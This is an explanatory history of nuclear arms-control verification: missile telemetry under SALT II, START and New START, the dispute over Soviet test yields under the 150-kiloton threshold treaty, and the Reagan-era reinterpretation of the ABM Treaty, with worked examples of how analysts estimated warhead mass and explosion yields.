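A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. After the main engines burn out, a small final stage called a bus aims at the first target, releases a warhead, changes course slightly and repeats the process. Engineers needed many test flights to make this accurate.

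The United States first flight-tested its two MIRV missiles, Minuteman III and Poseidon, on 16 August 1968, when the Soviet Union had not yet tested one. In June 1969 Senator Edward Brooke proposed that both sides stop such tests. His resolution grew into a call for a wider halt to new strategic weapons, and the Senate passed it by 72 votes to 6 in April 1970.

Supporters of a test ban said that time was short. Radar can detect a MIRV test because the warheads come down on separate tracks. But once a state has finished testing, a missile with MIRVs looks much like one without them, and an outsider would have to look under the nose cone to tell the difference.

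Even a test could be ambiguous. In 1968 the Soviet Union began flight-testing its large SS-9 missile with three warheads. The Pentagon pointed out that the warheads landed in a pattern resembling the layout of American missile silos. CIA analysts doubted that the Soviet crews could aim each warhead separately, which a MIRV missile must be able to do.

In April 1970, at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Vienna, the American delegation proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, and demanded on-site inspection. The Soviet delegation proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing. Each offer favored the side that made it. The United States had been testing MIRVs for more than a year and a half and could have gone on making and storing them under its own proposal, while Soviet engineers would have had to stop before their first test. The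 Soviet proposal would have let those engineers catch up, and nobody outside the factories could have checked the ban on production.

The two sides never resolved this difference. The first Minuteman III missiles entered service that June, and the Soviet Union began its own MIRV tests in 1973. Kissinger told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences in 1969 and 1970. A test ban would have been fairest before August 1968, while neither side had anything to preserve. By 1970 a ban would have frozen an American lead, so the Soviet government had little reason to accept one.

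### What telemetry reveals

Engineers rarely recover much of a missile after a test, so they fit it with instruments that radio data to the ground. This telemetry includes acceleration, engine pressure and the guidance system's commands. A foreign listening post can record the same signal. The Congressional Research Service explains that analysts can use the signal to work out the missile's launch weight, how long each stage burned and how often the missile manoeuvred to release a warhead. They can also estimate its throw-weight, which is the payload it can deliver, including its warheads, the stage that releases them and any decoys.

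A simplified case shows how they can weigh a warhead they have never seen. Above the atmosphere, an accelerometer on the bus registers the push of the engine but not gravity, so the mass of the bus and its load is the thrust F divided by the acceleration. If the thrust stays constant and the acceleration rises from a₁ to a₂ when a warhead leaves, then

mass of the warhead = F(1/a₁ − 1/a₂)

If the thrust is 10,000 newtons and the acceleration rises from 2.50 to 2.63 metres per second squared when the bus releases a warhead, the mass of the bus and its load falls from 4,000 kg to about 3,802 kg. The warhead therefore has a mass of about 198 kg.

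An analyst who does not know the thrust can still tell that the warhead made up 4.9 per cent of the total mass, because that figure depends only on the two accelerations. Real signals are messier, partly because the bus also gets lighter as it burns fuel, perhaps by 3 or 4 kg per second with an engine of this size. But this raises the acceleration gradually, whereas releasing a warhead makes it jump.

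### The flight-test rules of SALT II

According to the Federation of American Scientists, one American aim when the second round of SALT began in 1972 was to restrain "qualitative developments", meaning better weapons rather than more of them. President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty relied heavily on what each side could observe in the other's flight tests.

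Each side could test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and it had to be a "light" one. To distinguish new missiles from modified ones, the negotiators counted a missile as new if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant from any that the state had flown by 1 May 1979. It was also new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent. On a missile 20 metres long with a throw-weight of 1,000 kg, engineers could change the length by a metre and the throw-weight by 50 kg. They could reduce the weight further, but only by removing warheads, decoys or the fuel to carry them.

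A state also had to settle on a fixed design for its one permitted new missile. It could change the missile's size and weight during the first 25 launches, or until deployment if that came sooner, after which the same 5 per cent limit applied. The missiles flown in the last 12 of those launches could not differ from one another by more than 10 per cent, so the state could not test a wide range of designs and choose among them later.

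SALT II also used tests to count warheads. If a state had ever flown a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher for that type counted towards the limit on MIRV launchers, whatever the missiles inside carried. Neither side therefore had to look inside the other's nose cones, and each had a reason not to test a missile with MIRVs unless it meant to deploy them. The treaty also barred both sides from flying an existing type of ICBM with more warheads than that type had already carried in a test, which was ten for the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18.

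A bus could practise releasing extra warheads without carrying them, so the negotiators also counted release manoeuvres. An SS-18 that turned, aimed and paused twelve times in one test would have broken the limit of ten even if it had released nothing.

Under another rule, if an existing single-warhead missile had a device for aiming the warhead, the warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. Otherwise a state could have tested a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kg and a single 300 kg warhead, and later used the spare capacity for two more warheads.

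Verifying the rules on throw-weight and release manoeuvres depended on good telemetry. Satellite photographs could show a missile's length and diameter, but not the weight of what was inside.

### Coded signals and the posts in Iran

The Soviet Union had begun to encrypt some of its telemetry. Encrypted signals from SS-18 tests in 1978 alarmed American officials and held up the final SALT II negotiations. The ABM Treaty banned deliberate concealment but did not mention telemetry, so the Americans wanted the new treaty to address it explicitly.

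The negotiators compromised. Each side could transmit test data however it liked, including in code, but could not deny the other side information "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The negotiators did not list the measurements that verification required. The Congressional Research Service points out that this left the state conducting the test to decide what it could encrypt.

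A list of the telemetry channels the United States needed would have solved part of the problem, but American officials did not want to supply one. Soviet engineers would have learned from it which channels American posts could intercept and understand. Without a list, Soviet officials could maintain that they had hidden nothing relevant.

Meanwhile, the United States lost two of its best listening posts during the Iranian revolution of 1978–79. The stations, at Behshahr and Kabkan in northern Iran, had recorded signals from the main Soviet test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, said it would take about a year to recover enough capability to verify SALT II. The press reported that the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, had told senators that full recovery would take until 1984. Both estimates could have been right, because verifying the treaty did not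 require everything the posts had collected.

Distance mattered because these radio signals travel in straight lines and the Earth is curved. From Kabkan, roughly 1,000 km from Tyuratam, a receiver at ground level could pick up a missile once it had climbed to about 80 km. At 2,000 km, the missile must climb to more than 300 km, and its first stage burns out long before then. The United States later used stations in western China, which were closer to the missiles' flight path but nearly 2,000 km from Tyuratam, so they could not fully replace the Iranian posts for the first minutes of a flight.

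### The SS-25 dispute

SALT II never came into force. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put it aside, but each government said it would not undercut the treaty's terms as long as the other didn't.

In October 1982 the Soviet Union first flew the SS-24, a missile with ten warheads, and declared it its one new type. The following February it flew a smaller missile with a single warhead, the Topol, which NATO called the SS-25. The Soviet government said the Topol was a modernised SS-13, a solid-fuel missile from the 1960s, and not a new type.

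The Reagan administration disagreed. It calculated that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than 5 per cent, which made the SS-25 a second new type. It added that, even if the Soviet description were right, the SS-25 appeared to break another rule, because its warhead weighed less than half of the throw-weight. Soviet officials replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and therefore overstated the difference between the two missiles.

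The Soviet Union had encrypted most of the SS-25's telemetry. Reagan's first report to Congress on Soviet compliance, in January 1984, called the missile a "probable violation" but described the evidence as somewhat ambiguous. The American government had usable data on the warhead's weight from only one test. By the end of 1985 it had dropped "probable" from its finding that the missile violated the limit on new types.

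A 5 per cent limit was hard to verify with this evidence. If American analysts could estimate each missile's throw-weight to within 10 per cent, and the two errors were independent, their comparison of the missiles would have been uncertain by about 14 per cent, nearly three times the difference they were looking for. The estimate for the older missile was also hard to improve, because the relevant tests had taken place more than a decade earlier.

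Figures that the two governments exchanged for the 1991 START treaty support the American claim. They gave throw-weights of 600 kg for the SS-13 and 1,000 kg for the SS-25, a difference of two-thirds. START measured throw-weight by its own rules, so the figures do not fully settle the SALT II question, but it seems unlikely that a different definition could have reduced the difference to 5 per cent.

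The dispute did not stop the SS-25, which entered service in 1985. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by SALT II, citing Soviet violations, and in November the country exceeded one of the treaty's limits. The treaty's restriction on development had failed partly because the Soviet Union controlled much of the evidence. The United States was confident enough to accuse the Soviet Union but could not publish convincing proof.

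### START's answer

Under START, which the two presidents signed on 31 July 1991, a state testing a missile could no longer judge for itself which data the other side needed. During every flight test, it had to broadcast all the measurements taken on board. It could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a beam too narrow for foreigners to pick up, or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. The treaty specified the exemptions.

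The state also had to hand over recordings, which the *Protocol on Telemetric Information* required within 50 days of each flight at first and later within 65. The tapes filled gaps in what foreign posts had picked up. The posts' own recordings could be used to check the tapes, since an altered tape might not match the signal the other side had already recorded.

A missile sends its measurements as a stream of binary digits, which engineers group into "words" and then into "frames". A foreign analyst with a tape of that stream may not know where one measurement ends and the next begins. The testing state therefore had to explain the format of the frames and any processing that its equipment had applied. For the measurements that showed how fast the stages and the bus accelerated, when they separated and when the warheads left, it also had to supply the names and the formulas for converting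 the numbers into physical quantities.

Each side also had to let the other acquire machines to play the tapes. American officials demonstrated theirs in Washington in August 1992, and Russian officials did the same in Moscow the following January.

The testing state also had to calculate the missile's acceleration throughout the flight, at least five times a second and to a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared. In the earlier example, the acceleration rose by only 0.13 when the missile released the 198 kg warhead. With one reading before the release and one after it, an error of 0.1 in each could make the warhead seem to weigh 500 kg or nothing. But ten seconds of data on either side of the release provide 50 readings each. If the errors are random, averaging the readings cuts the uncertainty in the warhead's weight to about 30 kg, once the analyst has allowed for the fuel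 burned.

The testing state still chose which measurements to take, a loophole that would also matter if AI developers handed over logs of their training runs. It could have left out an accelerometer, but the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* notes that the state would still have had to give the other side an acceleration profile, based on engineering estimates if necessary. A state that removed too many instruments would also have learned less from its own flight.

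START also relaxed the rule that had caused the SS-25 dispute, so analysts no longer had to base an accusation on a small difference between two uncertain weights. An increase in throw-weight now made a missile a new type only if the increase was at least 21 per cent and the length of the first stage had also changed by at least 5 per cent. A change in the number of stages, the propellant, the launch weight or the overall dimensions could still be enough by itself.

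### What the two sides kept back

The exemptions covered no more than 11 flight tests a year. At most four of these could involve any one type of missile that had flown with a bus. A flight that used both encryption and a capsule counted twice.

- **Capsules:** A state could use them only for measurements taken inside a re-entry vehicle, the cone that protects a warhead, while hot gas around it blocked radio signals. It had to hand over the tape if it recovered the capsule. The American Minuteman II could store such data throughout its flight, because redesigning an old missile would have been difficult and expensive.
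- **Encryption:** A state could encrypt data from missiles it had retired, and from two tests a year of one type still in service. Even then it could encrypt only data about the front section, which carries the warheads, and only after that section had separated. It could never encrypt data about the rocket stages or the bus.

The two sides also did not have to explain all the data they shared. They did not have to explain the format of signals from the re-entry vehicles. For the rest of the missile, they had to name only the measurements bearing on acceleration, separation and the release of warheads. A foreign analyst might have had a complete recording from some other instrument without knowing what it measured.

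These exceptions protected information about the design and performance of warheads, but they left the treaty's limits largely checkable. START capped total throw-weight and restricted the number of warheads that each missile type could carry in a test. The data on stages, buses and releases were directly relevant to both limits. An annex, the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, barred each side from publishing the data it received from the other.

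Sharing test data had been unattractive when one side feared exposing its missiles and the other feared exposing what its intelligence could collect. Under START, both sides gave up the same kind of information, and neither had to reveal which signals its posts had been able to intercept. Each could also learn about the other's modern missiles, including the American Peacekeeper and Trident II. The Congressional Research Service reports that most analysts thought the exchange improved each side's understanding of the other's missiles and may have prevented worst-case estimates.

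Both governments said they would voluntarily stop encrypting and jamming telemetry from their flight tests 120 days after signing START, although the treaty did not come into force until December 1994.

### New START's smaller exchange

When START expired in December 2009, Russia was developing new missiles while the United States was mostly testing old ones. Russian negotiators argued that a full exchange of telemetry would therefore be unequal. The Obama administration wanted to keep part of the exchange, partly because, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted, some senators were expected to object strongly to losing the data.

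New START, which the two countries signed in April 2010, provided for an exchange of telemetry on equal numbers of launches, up to five a year. The table compares the treaty with its predecessors.

| Subject | SALT II, 1979 | START, 1991 | New START, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Banned if it impeded verification | Banned, with narrow exemptions | Banned only on flights chosen for exchange |
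| Recordings | No exchange | Exchange after every flight test | Exchange for up to five launches a year |
| Help in reading them | None | Format, names of key measurements and acceleration profile | Format and encoding |
| Throw-weight | Limits on individual missiles | Limits on individual missiles and on the total | No limit |
| Basis for counting warheads | Flight tests | Number assigned to each type, with flight tests as evidence | Declarations, with inspections |

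The last two rows show why the exchange could shrink. Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, describes the change in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. START counted every SS-18 as carrying ten warheads, because that was the most it had carried in a test. Under New START, inspectors looked at the front of selected missiles to check how many warheads each carried. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said that the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify the new treaty.

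The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, complained that the two sides had agreed on only one exchange a year and predicted that Russia would hand over data from ageing missiles. This fear was reasonable, because the testing state chose which flights to share data from and could encrypt the others. But it was mainly about losing intelligence rather than checking Russian compliance with the treaty. The restrictions on new types of missile had lapsed with START, so a new Russian missile with a larger throw-weight would not have broken New START, and better telemetry could not have exposed a violation of that kind.

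### Suspension and expiry

President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, though Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. Inside Defense reported that the State Department disclosed on 1 June that the United States had stopped giving Russia telemetry in response. The two governments were no longer exchanging any test data.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the central limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement. His administration wanted one that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

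Those six months produced no treaty. In August a source said that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have started "yesterday" because they would take a long time, DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

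On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen. In their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but did not mention missile tests or verification. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the leaders set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. The Arms Control Association wrote in its December editorial that there were still no negotiations with either Russia or China.

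The United States and Russia can still watch each other's flight tests with satellites, radars and listening posts, but neither has to leave its telemetry readable. Each has the recordings it received under START. The Congressional Research Service expected them to remain useful as long as the missiles they describe stayed in service, but Russia has been replacing its SS-25s with newer missiles.

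## 1974–1990: the 150-kiloton limit and the dispute over measuring yields

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, limited each underground nuclear weapon test to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American analysts had to estimate the yields of Soviet tests from abroad, just as they had to estimate the weight on which they based their accusation over the SS-25.

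Observers verifying a total ban only have to detect an explosion and establish that it was nuclear, because a test of any size is a violation. A threshold leaves most tests legal, so observers have to measure the yield of each one. Seismometers all over the world could detect a test near the 150-kiloton limit, but observers could not easily tell from the readings whether its yield was 140 kilotons or 190.

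### Choosing the number

A new agreement on missiles was not ready, so Nixon and Brezhnev wanted something else to sign at their summit. Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the delegations drafted the treaty in advance and left the limit blank. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Kissinger raised the figure to 150 before the Soviet side could answer, because the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing lower.

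van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, argue that verification had little to do with the choice, since foreign stations could have monitored any of the three limits. A cap of 150 kilotons hardly disturbed the American weapons programme. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage. Very large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could use the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where American officials thought it had tested up to three megatons.

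The cap was meant to stop both sides from testing weapons "beyond the fractional-megaton range" (*Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, White House, 1976). But it did not take effect until spring 1976, and both sides used the delay to run large tests. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later told senators that the American tests had supplied the data for the MX and Trident II warheads and the B83 bomb. He assumed that Soviet designers had used their tests the same way.

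A government could also have disguised a large weapon test as an engineering project. The Soviet Union carried out 122 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes between 1965 and 1988, according to Nordyke's *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*. Some hollowed out caverns in salt for storing gas condensate. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of May 1976 therefore applied the 150-kiloton limit to single explosions away from the weapons test sites and allowed up to 1,500 kilotons in total for a group fired together.

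Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Either side could ask for an explanation.

### Hot rock and cold rock

American seismologists had worked out how magnitude relates to yield mainly from tests in Nevada. The mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of the P-wave energy. The rock beneath the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and carries the waves well. An explosion there therefore registers a higher magnitude at distant stations than one of the same yield in Nevada. Evernden and Marsh (1987) called the difference "magnitude bias".

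Seismologists could estimate the bias without access to the Soviet site by comparing P-wave magnitudes with surface-wave magnitudes, since surface waves largely bypass the hot part of the mantle. The results for the two sites differed by 0.3 to 0.4 units.

If b is the slope of the magnitude–yield relation, an uncorrected bias multiplies the estimated yield by 10 to the power of bias/b. For a bias of 0.35 and a slope of 0.75,

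10^(0.35/0.75) = 10^0.467 ≈ 2.9

The table shows how this changes the estimated yield of a Soviet test at the legal limit, and how small a test would have to be to look legal.

| Correction for bias | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test | Largest Soviet test that would appear legal |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 440 kilotons | about 51 kilotons |
| 0.175 (half) | about 257 kilotons | about 88 kilotons |
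| 0.35 (full) | 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

The American government had already seen the effect on its own territory. In 1965 it fired Longshot, an 80-kiloton device, on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### The accusations

When the limit took effect, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for bias, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be sure not to underestimate a Soviet test. This caution raised the risk of false accusations. With half the correction, a legal test of 100 kilotons would have been estimated at 171.

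The government increased the correction several times over the following decade, but the Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "likely" violations. It had two main arguments. Several Soviet tests had produced much larger P-waves than American 150-kiloton tests. The largest explosions in Kazakhstan had also grown noticeably about two years after the treaty was signed, as if Soviet testers had first kept to the limit and then abandoned it.

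The first argument depended on the size of the correction. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced estimates by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, P-waves alone gave yields between 140 and 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Adding surface waves, where available, lowered the average to 150.

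The second argument relied on a guess about Soviet behaviour. The Soviet Union might simply have moved its larger tests from Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan, and explosion sizes had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty.

Even with a perfect correction, some legal tests would have appeared too large. American officials described their estimates as accurate to "a factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. At that accuracy, if a state fired 20 devices at exactly 150 kilotons, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one would measure 225 kilotons or more. Under some methods, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, as did about as many American tests measured the same way. Statisticians at Livermore, a weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviet tests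 as a whole were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

The Pentagon drew a more alarming conclusion from the same uncertainty. In 1987 Pentagon official Robert Barker told senators that a test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300. But there is only about one chance in 40 that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less, and about one in 64,000 that three such tests all would be. These odds assume that the errors are random and vary from one test to the next. A mistake in the bias correction would affect every test in the same direction, so a violator who knew about it could exploit it repeatedly. Averaging more recordings would have reduced the random scatter but not the bias.

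The remedy was calibration, which means recording explosions of known yield at the test site. The treaty's original protocol required each side to supply the yields of two past tests for every geologically distinct testing area, but only after ratification. Carter set the treaty aside to pursue a total ban. Senators later withheld their consent partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. Without ratification, the United States did not receive the data that would have reduced those doubts. Many experts also questioned whether yields supplied by the Soviet Union would be very useful unless someone could check them.

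### Private seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration declined. The following May the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near each country's main test site.

On 9 July 1986 scientists from universities in California, Nevada and Colorado opened a monitoring station in Kazakhstan, the first Western one at a Soviet nuclear test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the permanent stations that followed, with vaults set in granite and boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep. Private foundations provided most of the American money. One aim was to find out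 how strongly the local rock absorbed seismic waves, which bore directly on the dispute over yields.

The stations were sensitive enough that one recorded a ten-ton chemical explosion near the test site from 255 km away. But seismologists still needed a large nuclear explosion of known yield to calibrate the site. The project's more immediate effect was political, since it proved that the Soviet government would admit foreign instruments. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations of its own in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, and Barker complained to the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" behind their estimates of Soviet yields.

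### A cable crushed by the shock wave

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which American scientists had developed in the mid-1970s. Before a test, engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and a recorder at the surface measures how much is still intact. The larger the explosion, the faster the cable shortens.

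Analysts convert the measurements into a yield with an empirical formula,

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t/W^(1/3))^0.475

where R is the distance in metres that the shock wave has travelled, W is the yield in kilotons and t is the time in milliseconds. After two milliseconds the shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion has travelled about 21.0 metres, and that from a 200-kiloton explosion about 22.1 metres. An error of one metre in the position of the cable can therefore change the estimate by about 50 kilotons, so engineers have to survey the hole very carefully.

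The estimate also depends on the rock and on which few milliseconds of data analysts use. Data from Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, gave an average of 110 kilotons over a wide interval and 60 kilotons over a narrower one that earlier experience had shown to be suitable. Placing the bomb at one end of a long canister can also change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four.

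CORRTEX and seismology both infer a test's yield from how the surrounding rock moves, although officials said CORRTEX was better because it was a direct measurement. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the two methods' accuracy for tests above about 50 kilotons, expressing the uncertainty as a factor. A smaller factor means a better estimate.

| Method | Factor of uncertainty |
|---|---|
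| P-waves alone, as in official estimates of Soviet tests | 2 |
| Several types of seismic wave, Soviet site not calibrated | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Several types of seismic wave, Soviet site calibrated | 1.3 |
| CORRTEX | 1.3 |

Combining different types of seismic wave reduces the uncertainty in yield estimates because the waves' random errors are largely independent. At the Nevada site, P-waves alone gave an uncertainty factor of 1.45 and two other seismic measures gave 1.74 and 2.13, but a weighted average of all three gave 1.33.

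CORRTEX was still useful because it could check the yields of the explosions used for calibration. Once the site was calibrated, seismologists could monitor it from a distance and re-estimate the yields of past tests from old recordings. The Office of Technology Assessment noted an argument that the Soviet Union would hardly have invited such measurements if it had been cheating.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

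In 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each government let the other's scientists measure one nuclear explosion at its test site. The first explosion took place in Nevada that August. The *Washington Post* reported that measurements from the two CORRTEX cables indicated yields of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the 150-kiloton limit. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, readings from distant Soviet seismometers indicated a yield of 140 kilotons.

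The State Department said the test was "in conformity" with the limit, and the chief American negotiator said its yield had clearly been below 150 kilotons. Their conclusion was reasonable, since a method with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 can easily measure a 140-kiloton test as 163 kilotons. But American officials were now making the same allowance for error that seismologists had asked them to make for Soviet tests.

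The second explosion took place in September near Semipalatinsk, the site American scientists had been arguing about, and they measured its yield themselves. The Soviet Union also supplied the yields of five earlier tests. The American government refused to publish any of these figures, so outside seismologists needed another source. In 1989 a Soviet journal printed the yields of many past explosions. A distant Norwegian station had picked up weak signals from four of the more recent ones, and the yields estimated from those signals were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures. Four tests are a small sample, but the result agreed with what seismologists had predicted from the geology.

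In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling the Soviet tests "likely" violations and reported to Congress only that "past evidence suggested" some had exceeded the limit.

### Who gained from the dispute

van der Vink and Paine believe that opponents of further limits used the accusations to delay a comprehensive test ban. CORRTEX works only if the testing state announces an explosion and lets foreigners drill next to it, so it cannot detect a secret test. The more time negotiators spent on it, the less they spent on the seismic network that a total ban would need. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that officials who wanted to slow the movement towards a ban regarded these limitations as virtues. White House officials told *Scientific American* much the same in private.

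Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted a ban and had set up the private stations, but the statements from officials support his case. The best reply is that the inflated estimates began before Reagan took office, and that Carter's administration protested about them while it was seeking a comprehensive ban, so the original error was not meant to prevent one. Reagan's officials also said openly that the United States would have to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and they could point out that nobody had calibrated the Soviet site. Their position became much harder to defend after they turned down seismic stations that would have supplied some of the missing data. The Soviet weapons laboratories may have had similar motives, since they too faced pressure at home to stop testing and welcomed CORRTEX.

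In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new protocols for both treaties. According to the Arms Control Association, the protocols combined shock-wave measurements, seismic monitoring and on-site inspections to verify the 150-kiloton limit. The Senate approved the treaties unanimously in September, and they came into force on 11 December, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

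## 1983–2002: the Reagan administration's reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty

The dispute over Soviet yields was about measurement, and better data largely settled it. In the same years, the two governments also argued over what their negotiators had meant by a few words in the 1972 ABM Treaty.

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His speech led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which studied lasers, particle beams and small homing rockets that might destroy missiles from orbit. Article V of the ABM Treaty banned developing and testing space-based defences, and the American negotiators had understood this ban to begin with field tests. SDI's engineers could therefore study space weapons but could not legally test them in orbit.

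### McFarlane's announcement

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on the television programme *Meet the Press* that the treaty "approved and authorized" the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts" and restricted only their deployment. Under this broad interpretation, Article V covered the interceptors, launchers and radars of 1972 but not lasers or particle beams. Both governments had until then followed the narrow interpretation, under which the article covered every technology.

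Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had prepared the supporting analysis in two and a half weeks. He consulted only one of the treaty's negotiators, Paul Nitze, who now advised Reagan on arms control. The day after the broadcast, Nitze warned McFarlane in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* that the law was ambiguous. He added that the planned five-year, $26 billion programme complied with the traditional reading, and recommended assuring Congress and the allies that SDI would stay within its existing limits.

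Several NATO governments protested. Later that month, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States considered the broad interpretation fully justified but would keep to the narrow one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. The administration kept the narrow limits as a policy, which a president could change, but denied that they were a legal obligation.

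### Sofaer's case

Sofaer relied mainly on Article II and Agreed Statement D. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer treated the list as part of the definition. He concluded that a laser was not an ABM component, because it is none of the three, and that Article V therefore did not apply to it.

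Agreed Statement D requires the two sides to agree on limits for defences "based on other physical principles" that might be "created in the future". Lawyers usually assume that each part of a treaty has some effect, but if lasers already counted as ABM systems, Article III had banned their deployment and the statement was redundant. According to Nitze, both governments also accepted that "created" could include development and testing, which helped Sofaer's case.

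In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, McConnell (1987) presented the Senate with the findings of Republican committee staff, who made a further argument from the treaty's text. Article V also bans launchers that reload rapidly, but it has no equivalent rule for lasers, which can fire continuously. The staff inferred that the drafters were not thinking of lasers.

The strongest argument for the broad interpretation was reciprocity. In 1971 the Americans asked for an explicit ban on future devices, and the Soviet delegation resisted. Soviet officials generally considered themselves bound only by what they had formally accepted. If Moscow could later deny that it had given up testing lasers in space, the United States would be observing a limit that did not bind the Soviet Union. In May 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* quoted Nitze telling reporters, "The Soviets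 did not bind themselves to the narrow view."

### The negotiators' reply

Gerard Smith, Raymond Garthoff, Sidney Graybeal and nearly all the other senior American negotiators rejected this reading. So did Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, after studying the classified negotiating record.

They pointed out that Article II first defines an ABM system by what it does, and that "currently" implies that its parts may change. When Garthoff proposed the word, he reminded the Soviet diplomats that both sides expected future systems. The diplomats accepted it the next day, but confided that it had led to "a very delicate situation within the Soviet delegation". The Republican committee staff replied that the Soviet side had agreed only on the understanding that limits on future systems would come elsewhere in the treaty. That is true, but it does not help Sofaer much,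 because the limit does not have to be in the definition. If lasers count as ABM systems under Article II, Article V limits them.

Agreed Statement D was also not redundant when the delegations wrote it, because they settled it before they finished Article III. It supplies a standard that Article III lacks, by covering new components "capable of substituting for" the old ones. The statement's opening words refer to Article III, which deals with permitted deployments at fixed sites on land, where both sides could lawfully develop and test new technologies. The word "created" therefore makes sense without any right to test in space. The narrow interpretation also explains the lack of a rule on rapid-fire lasers, since it bans mobile lasers altogether and allows fixed ones to be deployed only if the treaty is amended.

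Sofaer's own 1987 analysis further weakened his case. In it, he conceded that both sides had believed that Articles I, II and III together banned the deployment of defences based on other physical principles. Those articles could ban such defences only if the term "ABM systems" included them. Article V uses the same term, and Sofaer had no good reason to give it a different meaning there.

The negotiators could also cite an exchange with the Soviets. The American draft of Article V had listed interceptors, launchers, radars and "other devices" that performed the same functions. Viktor Karpov, a Soviet negotiator, proposed replacing the list with "ABM systems and their components". On 15 September 1971 Graybeal asked whether this meant "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed that it did. Sofaer suggested that Karpov might have had improved radars and faster interceptors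 in mind. This reading is strained, because Karpov's phrase was meant to replace a list that explicitly included other devices. A better objection is that the account comes from American notes that no Soviet official signed.

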